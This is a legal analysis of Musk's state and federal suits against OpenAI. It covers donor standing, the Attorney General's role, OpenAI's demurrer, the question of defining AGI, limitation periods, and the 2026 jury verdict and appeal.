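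Two other law professors took a similar view of donors when they spoke to Fortune about the federal case in October 2024. Luís Calderón Gómez of Cardozo Law School said in *Elon Musk's chances against OpenAI look grim* (Hetzner, 2024) that donors "don't have a lot of recourse" under American law. He thought Musk would do better to present himself as a co-founder who had signed a binding document, if he could produce one. He was more hopeful about a case brought by the state, and said he would "probably sue" if he worked in the Attorney General's office. Brian Quinn of Boston College said of donors' attempts to recover or redirect their money, "All those cases fail," and expected the court to throw out Musk's suit at the first opportunity.

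### What the Attorney General did

In early 2024, the consumer group Public Citizen asked California's Attorney General, Rob Bonta, to review OpenAI's nonprofit status. It wrote again after Musk sued, citing his allegations as evidence that OpenAI had abandoned its mission. Its *New Musk Lawsuit Provides Evidence that OpenAI Has Abandoned its Nonprofit Mission* argued that if OpenAI had done so, California law required OpenAI, Inc. to dissolve and pass the value of its assets, probably billions of dollars, to other charities. That remedy would have given Musk nothing and gone much further than the orders he sought.

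Local News Matters, citing court records, reported that Bonta had not tried to join the state suit by April 2024. His office told Hetzner that it would neither confirm nor deny any investigation, so his absence from the suit does not show that he was ignoring OpenAI.

In the federal case, Musk and Zilis, by then a fellow plaintiff, applied for relator status and listed California Attorney General Rob Bonta as a defendant because he had not responded to their requests to join on their side. Bonta's office refused the application on 14 April 2025, according to OpenAI's *Statement of Recent Decision* (2025). The office said Musk had not shown that his action would benefit the public and that he seemed to want OpenAI's charitable assets for his own purposes, according to Reuters' *California attorney general declines to join Musk's lawsuit against OpenAI*. Two months earlier, Musk had led a $97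 billion bid for control of OpenAI.

Musk's lawyer replied that the office had misunderstood the bid, because Musk did not want to buy OpenAI if its nonprofit structure stayed the same. This is at best a partial answer, since someone can object to a sale and still hope to be the buyer. In June the office declined to reconsider, writing that there was "no statutory basis" for doing so, as MLex's *Musk won't get do-over on California AG joining suit against OpenAI* (2025) reported.

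The Attorney General's reasoning about public benefit in 2025 resembles a mistake that Traynor identified in *Holt*. In that case, the Attorney General had decided not to act because the college's changes would not harm the public interest. Traynor called that test "clearly incorrect" because the right question was whether the college was keeping to its purposes. But in 2025 the office was also deciding whether Musk should sue in the state's name, and his motives and business interests were plainly relevant to that decision.

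OpenAI (2026) told the federal court that Bonta, California's attorney general, and his Delaware counterpart had reviewed its restructuring plans for more than a year and negotiated changes, including terms confirming the nonprofit's control, before approving the restructuring. The deal closed on 28 October 2025 and left Microsoft with a 27% stake, according to Bloomberg Government's *OpenAI, Microsoft Lose Last Chance to Avoid Trial With Musk* (2026).

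Brakman Reiser's fear therefore only partly came true. The state did not sue OpenAI over its past conduct, but it used its supervisory power to shape what OpenAI did next.

### How the federal court treated standing

Gonzalez Rogers first addressed Musk's standing in a footnote to her March 2025 ruling on the injunction. For the purposes of that motion, she found that he could sue as a settlor, "given the modern trend in that direction". She added that if a charitable trust existed, the other factors would favour an injunction, because using the public's money to fund a nonprofit's conversion into a for-profit causes serious and irreparable harm. Musk lost the motion because he had not shown that a trust probably existed.

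The same order from the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California disposed of a self-dealing claim against OpenAI's leaders that Musk and Zilis had brought derivatively, meaning on OpenAI, Inc.'s behalf. California's self-dealing statute reserves such claims for the Attorney General, relators and the corporation's own directors, officers and members. Neither plaintiff was any of these, and being a former member was not enough. In May 2025 Gonzalez Rogers also dismissed the two other derivative claims, which concerned breach of fiduciary duty, for lack of standing. Brakman Reiser was right that neither a past board seat nor a large donation let Musk sue on the charity's behalf.

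The claim for breach of charitable trust, which Musk brought in his own name, did better. OpenAI asked the judge to reject it without a trial, arguing that California had never accepted that settlors could sue merely because they were settlors. *Holt* had adopted the approach of the Second Restatement of Trusts, which expressly excluded settlors from those who could sue. The Third Restatement includes them, but OpenAI said no California court had endorsed the change.

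In January 2026 Judge Gonzalez Rogers of the U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California ruled against OpenAI. She reasoned that California courts routinely consult the Third Restatement as an update of the Second and do not adopt it one provision at a time. She also found that Musk's "special interest" in the trust, together with an "arguable quasi-contractual interest", brought him within section 5142.

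This is a reasonable prediction of where California law is heading, but parts of it are open to challenge. She treated *L.B. Research* as a case about a donor enforcing a trust, although Vogel had decided it mainly as a contract case. Section 5142 does not mention special interests. Her ruling on state law does not bind California's courts, so a San Francisco judge hearing the 2024 suit could have ruled the other way.

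OpenAI also objected because Musk had given the money through donor-advised funds and the fiscal sponsor YC.org, which owned it before passing it on. OpenAI relied on *Pinkert v. Schwab Charitable Fund*, in which a federal appeals court ruled that a donor could not sue his fund for charging excessive fees. OpenAI added that no court had let a donor to such a fund sue the charity that eventually received the money.

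Gonzalez Rogers found *Pinkert* too different from Musk's case to decide the matter. Pinkert challenged the fund's fees and had kept no right to advise on where that money went, whereas Musk challenged what the final recipient did with a grant the fund had made on his recommendation. She also worried that siding with OpenAI would make a large number of charitable gifts harder to enforce. Her concern is understandable given how many donors use these funds, but the result is awkward because a donor can give up control of the money to get an immediate tax deduction and still go to court over its use.

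She then considered OpenAI's argument that Musk's donations created no trust because they were for its general purposes. She answered that a donor's terms can match what the charity already does, just as a gift to a research hospital can be specifically for medical research. She left for trial the disputed question of whether Musk had attached such terms. The jury never resolved it, because its May 2026 verdict was based on the time limit for suing.

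The sceptics of 2024 therefore underestimated donors' chances of getting to trial. Quinn wrongly predicted that the court would dismiss the suit early. Calderón Gómez's advice to stress the founding bargain over the donations also proved poor, since Musk dropped his contract claim and went to trial partly on claims based on his donations.

Musk still had trouble finding a remedy that fit his standing. According to OpenAI's April 2026 filing, he had asked in January for the OpenAI nonprofit to pay him personally more than $100 billion. This was close to the danger Brakman Reiser had described, that a competitor could use a lawsuit to take value out of a charity. Three weeks before the trial, he asked for the money to go to the nonprofit instead, and for the court to remove Altman from its board. OpenAI objected that he was now suing on the charity's behalf, which the judge had already said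 he could not do. It also objected that only a director, a sufficient number of members or the Attorney General could seek a director's removal. The objection about the money is less convincing than it looks, because enforcing a charitable trust usually means returning property to the charitable purpose, whoever brings the claim.

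## OpenAI's March 2024 motion, Musk's answer and the time limit

OpenAI attacked Musk's claims in three court filings during 2024. On 6 March it asked only for a specialist judge. On 27 March it asked the state court to throw out Musk's claims, or at least the most far-reaching orders he wanted. In October it moved to dismiss Musk's federal case, which added claims of fraud and racketeering. Fortune (2024) counted 14 alleged offences in that suit. The October motion described the 2015 emails as informal discussions that bound nobody, according to the cryptocurrency news site CryptoSlate.

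### The request for a specialist judge

In its March application, OpenAI called the suit frivolous but also said it needed "exceptional judicial management", the phrase California's court rules use for complex cases. OpenAI predicted many motions before trial and said the orders Musk sought would need continuing supervision. It also expected him, as a competitor, to use discovery (the stage when each side must hand over evidence) to get at its confidential records and technology.

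Musk objected to the request. Jason Lohr, a San Francisco lawyer, told the local news site Gazetteer SF that Musk wanted to argue broad themes and "stay out of the weeds", while OpenAI wanted to get into the details. The court sided with OpenAI and assigned the case to Judge Ethan Schulman, according to Gazetteer SF's *Elon vs. OpenAI*. This moved the hearing on OpenAI's request for dismissal from 24 April to the summer.

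### How a demurrer works

The main filing of 27 March was a demurrer, a request to dismiss claims because the facts alleged, even if true, would not support them. The judge works through it roughly as follows:

1. The judge looks at the complaint, its exhibits and any facts a court may accept without proof, such as the existence of an official record.
2. The judge assumes that the facts properly alleged are true, however hard they may be to prove later.
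3. The judge ignores bare conclusions, opinions and speculation.
4. The judge asks whether the remaining facts cover every element of each claim.
5. If they do not, the judge sustains the demurrer and decides whether the plaintiff may try again with an amended complaint.

Sonoma County Superior Court's *Tentative Rulings* (2025) set out most of these rules in a case about a house sale. The court also warned that a defendant cannot turn the hearing into a contest over evidence by submitting documents whose meaning is disputed.

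The third step caused Musk the most trouble. "The parties entered into a Founding Agreement" is closer to a conclusion than to a fact like "Altman sent this email on 24 June 2015", so a judge need not accept it unless other alleged facts support it. But the Sonoma court quoted an older decision that calls the difference between fact and conclusion "at most a matter of degree".

Under these rules, the judge could read the whole of Altman's June 2015 email, including the sentence about open-sourcing that Musk had left out of his argument, because Musk had attached it. But the judge generally could not rely on the emails OpenAI had published on its website that March, such as the one in which Musk answered "Yup" to becoming less open.

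### OpenAI's attack on the claims

OpenAI argued that Musk had not described any written, oral or implied contract. It called the Founding Agreement "make-believe" and said he could not sue on an agreement "that he cannot even plead into existence", Local News Matters reported.

This was a stronger argument against a written contract than against an implied one. Rhodes, in his ruling on the tyre retailer, repeated a California rule that a plaintiff suing on a written contract must quote its terms word for word or attach a copy. Other California decisions let the plaintiff describe the contract's legal effect instead. Even so, Musk had attached his documents, and the two terms in paragraph 24 of his complaint did not appear in them in that form. An implied contract has no text to attach, so he only had to allege conduct from which a court could infer one.

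OpenAI also argued that the documents did not support the terms Musk alleged. In passages of the filing quoted by the Bloomberg reporter Robert Burnson, OpenAI stressed that its certificate of incorporation promised only to seek to open-source technology "when applicable", and said this recognised the need for "an ongoing conversation" about what to release. The phrase "an ongoing conversation" comes from Altman's email, written almost six months before the certificate. OpenAI was therefore using one document to interpret another, as Musk wanted the judge to do, although it did not accept that the documents made a contract.

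OpenAI added that Musk had identified no provision that barred it from licensing its technology or kept an outsider from taking a board observer seat. The observer argument is hard to answer because neither term Musk alleged concerns who attends board meetings. The licensing argument is weaker because a promise never to withhold technology for commercial reasons, if it existed, would be hard to reconcile with an exclusive licence to Microsoft.

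The demurrer also covered the fiduciary-duty and unfair-competition claims. OpenAI complained that the pleading was so vague that it left everyone guessing at the allegations, according to Law360's *'Make Believe' Can't Form Basis Of Lawsuit, OpenAI Says* (2024). Vagueness is a recognised ground for a demurrer in California, but it is one of the easiest faults to repair, since the plaintiff can usually add detail.

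OpenAI's filing also said Musk had "abandoned OpenAI when his bid to dominate the venture failed" and now wanted to direct its affairs for his own commercial benefit. Mark Lemley, a professor at Stanford Law School, told Gazetteer SF that he had no inside knowledge but thought a similar motive was possible, because Musk was behind in AI and his company would find it easier to thrive if he could "hobble" OpenAI.

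This may well be true, but it should have had little effect on the demurrer. A rival can have a valid claim, and a judge does not decide at this stage why the plaintiff sued. Musk's motives would have mattered more later, if he had got as far as asking the judge for a discretionary order to change how OpenAI operated.

### Musk's answer

Musk filed his opposition in April and made three main arguments. He said that several documents read together can form a contract, in this case the certificate of incorporation and his written exchanges with the defendants. He cited an earlier case in which the terms of a corporate charter supported a claim for breach of contract. He also said that whether the Founding Agreement existed was a disputed question of fact, which the court should decide only after both sides had gathered evidence. According to Mike Scarcella's Reuters report *Elon Musk withdraws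 lawsuit against OpenAI* (2024), Musk also accused OpenAI of trying to "advance arguments that are based on disputed facts".

As Musk argued, a contract can be spread over several documents. But none of the documents he relied on contained his open-source term, and reading them together does not add it.

The charter argument has some force because courts often treat a corporation's charter as a contract, though usually one between the corporation and its shareholders or members. Musk was neither when he sued, and he wanted to enforce the charter as a founder and donor. A case about a shareholder's rights would not have settled whether a founder or donor could do so.

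Musk's best argument was that the agreement's existence was a question of fact. This argument is stronger for an implied contract than for a written one, because people can draw different conclusions from years of donations, recruiting and published research, while a judge can read the documents of a written contract without waiting for witnesses.

The demurrer would probably have narrowed the case without ending it. Local News Matters predicted this in April 2024, noting that courts often use such filings to pare down complicated suits, and Lohr also thought Musk's suit would probably survive. The federal ruling of May 2025 supports both predictions, since Gonzalez Rogers dismissed the express contract claim and let the implied one proceed. But Schulman would have applied California's pleading rules to a different complaint, and could have been stricter.

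### Why losing might not have ended the suit

California judges readily let plaintiffs amend their complaints. In the tyre-retailer case, Rhodes found the contract provisions void as a matter of law but still gave the plaintiff 20 days to file a new complaint, because this was the first demurrer and there was a reasonable possibility that the plaintiff could state a valid claim.

Musk had further evidence in a 2015 text exchange, which his lawyers relied on at the federal trial. Altman asked him for $30 million over five years, and Musk answered that they should discuss governance, because he did not want to pay for something that later went in "the wrong direction". Weeks later Altman wrote to him about a "pure play" nonprofit with a "crystal clear focus" on safely developing AI and distributing it widely, according to Law360's *OpenAI Beats Musk Suit Over For-Profit Restructuring* (2026).

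This comes closer to a condition on his donations than anything in the three exhibits he attached to the state complaint, though it is still a request to discuss governance and does not mention open-sourcing. But a judge deciding a demurrer has to read the allegations in the plaintiff's favour, and the exchange would have made it easier to infer a bargain in which Musk gave money in return for OpenAI being a nonprofit.

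### Whether a court could decide what counts as AGI

OpenAI filed a motion to strike alongside the demurrer, in case any claim survived. It asked the judge to remove Musk's requests for rulings on whether its technology was AGI, and his request for an order of specific performance, which OpenAI called "exorbitant and impractical."

OpenAI focused on Q*, the unreleased system that Musk said might be AGI. It said that "Musk does not even know what Q* is". It argued that courts exist to decide actual disputes, and that whether an unfinished technology amounted to AGI was a hypothetical and ill-defined question.

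Musk replied that OpenAI's argument assumed what it needed to prove. OpenAI's board had the power to decide when OpenAI had reached AGI, and he believed Altman had picked that board to be "captured, conflicted, and compliant". He said the board would never declare a system to be AGI, because the defendants wanted to keep supplying it to Microsoft. He argued that if a court could not examine a technology while it was "in development", OpenAI could keep it in development forever.

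Musk had identified a weakness in the arrangement, since the people deciding whether OpenAI had reached AGI had a commercial reason to say no. But a court did not have to rule on Q* in 2024. It could wait until OpenAI licensed or sold a particular system, whatever OpenAI called it, and then decide whether doing so broke the agreement. By then, experts would have a product to test.

GPT-4 was a more suitable subject for a ruling because OpenAI had already released it. Judges regularly decide technical questions with the help of expert witnesses, as in patent cases. The difficulty was that the judge would have had to choose a definition of AGI. GPT-4 arguably met Musk's broad description but not the stricter definition on OpenAI's website, and the 2015 documents contained neither.

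Musk's request for an order requiring OpenAI to follow the Founding Agreement raised a further problem, because California's Civil Code does not allow specific performance of an agreement whose terms are too uncertain to show exactly what someone must do. An order to publish GPT-4's design would be fairly precise, but an order to keep making research "available to the public", with an exception for safety, would send the parties back to court each time OpenAI withheld something. Schulman could have struck that request and still let Musk seek damages.

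### The withdrawal

Schulman never ruled on either motion. On 11 June 2024, the day before the rescheduled hearing, Musk's lawyers filed a form withdrawing the suit "without prejudice", which left him free to sue again in the same court or another. Musk dropped the case "without saying why", according to Bloomberg Law's *Musk Drops Suit Accusing OpenAI of Marring Founding Mission* (2024).

The timing of Musk's withdrawal is only weak evidence that he expected to lose, because the court would probably have let him amend his complaint even if it had ruled against him. Withdrawing spared him a public defeat and let him start again in federal court with different claims. But the time limits kept running, because a plaintiff who withdraws a suit and files another generally has to meet them as of the second filing.

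### The time limit and the choice of 2023

A statute of limitations sets the deadline for bringing a claim. The period normally starts when the last element of the claim occurs, which for a contract claim is usually the breach. Under California's discovery rule, it can start later, when the plaintiff discovers the claim or has reason to.

Musk sued on 29 February 2024, almost five years after OpenAI announced its for-profit arm, about three years and five months after Microsoft announced the GPT-3 licence, and less than a year after the release of GPT-4. The table shows how the time limit would have applied to each claim if it had run from the day of the event.

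| Claim in the state suit | Usual limit | For-profit arm (March 2019) | GPT-3 licence (September 2020) | GPT-4 (March 2023) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Contract, written | 4 years | Too late | In time | In time |
| Contract, oral or implied | 2 years | Too late | Too late | In time |
| Promissory estoppel | 4 years for a written promise, otherwise 2 | Too late | In time only if written | In time |
| Fiduciary duty | 4 years, or 3 if the claim is really one of fraud | Too late | In time only under the 4-year limit | In time |
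| Unfair competition | 4 years | Too late | In time | In time |
| Accounting | Follows the claim it depends on | Too late | Depends on that claim | In time |

OpenAI had created its for-profit arm too long ago to support any of the claims, and the discovery rule would not have helped Musk much, since OpenAI had announced the move publicly and Altman had sent him a draft of the announcement. The 2020 licence was too old for the type of contract claim most likely to survive the demurrer. This is probably the main reason Musk dated the breach to 2023, when, according to his complaint, OpenAI "set the founding agreement aflame" by releasing GPT-4. The later date also helped him in the short term, because a judge can sustain a demurrer on time-limit grounds only if the complaint itself shows that the claim is late.

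To make 2023 the first breach, Musk had to treat everything before it as allowed, including the 2020 licence. But when news of that licence came out in September 2020, he wrote publicly that it seemed "like the opposite of open" and that Microsoft had "essentially captured" OpenAI. The U.S. District Court for the Northern District of California included both remarks in its January 2026 order. They sound as if he thought OpenAI had already abandoned its principles, and they would have been awkward for him at a trial in San Francisco.

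Musk could have answered that GPT-4 was a separate breach. California law sometimes starts a new limitations period for each breach of a continuing duty, so a person who didn't sue over one breach can still sue over the next. This argument is reasonable for the contract claim but weaker for the fiduciary claim, which was about how OpenAI used his donations, because he made the last one in September 2020 and OpenAI may have spent the money well before 2023.

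### The federal verdict and the appeal

In federal court, Musk challenged OpenAI's whole move towards profit, so he could no longer rely on 2023 as the date of the first breach. He had to show that he had not known enough to sue earlier. He filed on 5 August 2024, so a claim with a three-year limit was late if he had discovered it, or should have, before 5 August 2021. The limit for unjust enrichment was two years.

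OpenAI asked Gonzalez Rogers to decide the point without a trial and proposed two dates, 2017 and 2019. Musk had testified that in 2017 he "started to suspect that he was being swindled", and by 2019 he had received the draft terms and draft announcement for the for-profit arm. Musk replied that OpenAI had changed gradually and that he discovered the true extent only in 2023, when Microsoft's $10 billion investment became public. He called the earlier disclosures "bare bones" and said the cap on investors' profits was illusory. In January 2026 the judge found that a jury could reasonably believe either side.

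Musk dropped his fraud claims on 25 April 2026, two days before the trial began, according to AI Law Wiki's *Musk v Altman et al*. That left claims of breach of charitable trust and unjust enrichment against the OpenAI defendants, and a claim that Microsoft had helped with the breach. MLex's *Jury will face eight questions to reach verdict* (2026) reported that the verdict form had eight questions, starting with the time limit.

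On 18 May, after less than two hours of deliberation, the nine jurors unanimously found that Musk had brought both claims against OpenAI too late. They therefore did not decide whether his donations had created a charitable trust or whether anyone had breached it. Nor did they decide OpenAI's "unclean hands" defence, which was that Musk did not deserve the court's help because he had behaved badly himself by trying to hire away its staff for a rival business. The verdict was advisory, but Gonzalez Rogers accepted it at once and dismissed the claims, including the one against Microsoft. She said there was "a substantial amount of evidence" for the jury's finding.

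Musk's public remarks from 2020 make the verdict easy to understand. He did have evidence in his favor, since nobody seems to have told him that OpenAI had moved nearly all of the nonprofit's assets into the new company. But the time limit starts once a plaintiff has reason to suspect a claim, even if he doesn't know every detail.

The verdict does not show that the state suit was also late. Its claims were mostly different, and Musk had filed them five months earlier and tied them to events in 2023. Microsoft invested another $2 billion in March 2021, less than three years before the state suit but more than three years before the federal one, so the delay from refiling put that investment outside the time limit. The delay probably made no difference to the result, because the evidence that Musk knew what was happening came mostly from 2017 to 2020.

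Musk called the outcome a "calendar technicality" and announced that he would appeal to the Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for the western states, according to The Decoder's *Elon Musk appeals $134 billion OpenAI loss, calls verdict a "calendar technicality"* (2026). He is right that nobody ruled on whether OpenAI had betrayed its mission. But his appeal will be difficult because when he knew enough to sue is a question of fact, and appeals courts rarely overturn findings of fact. Gonzalez Rogers suggested as much after the verdict, according to Fortune.

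On 26 May Musk's lawyers were still preparing the appeal, Mike Swift of MLex reported in *Following OpenAI win over Musk, doubts remain about antitrust claims* (2026). They were also preparing for a possible second phase of the federal case, on his claims that OpenAI and Microsoft had broken competition law.
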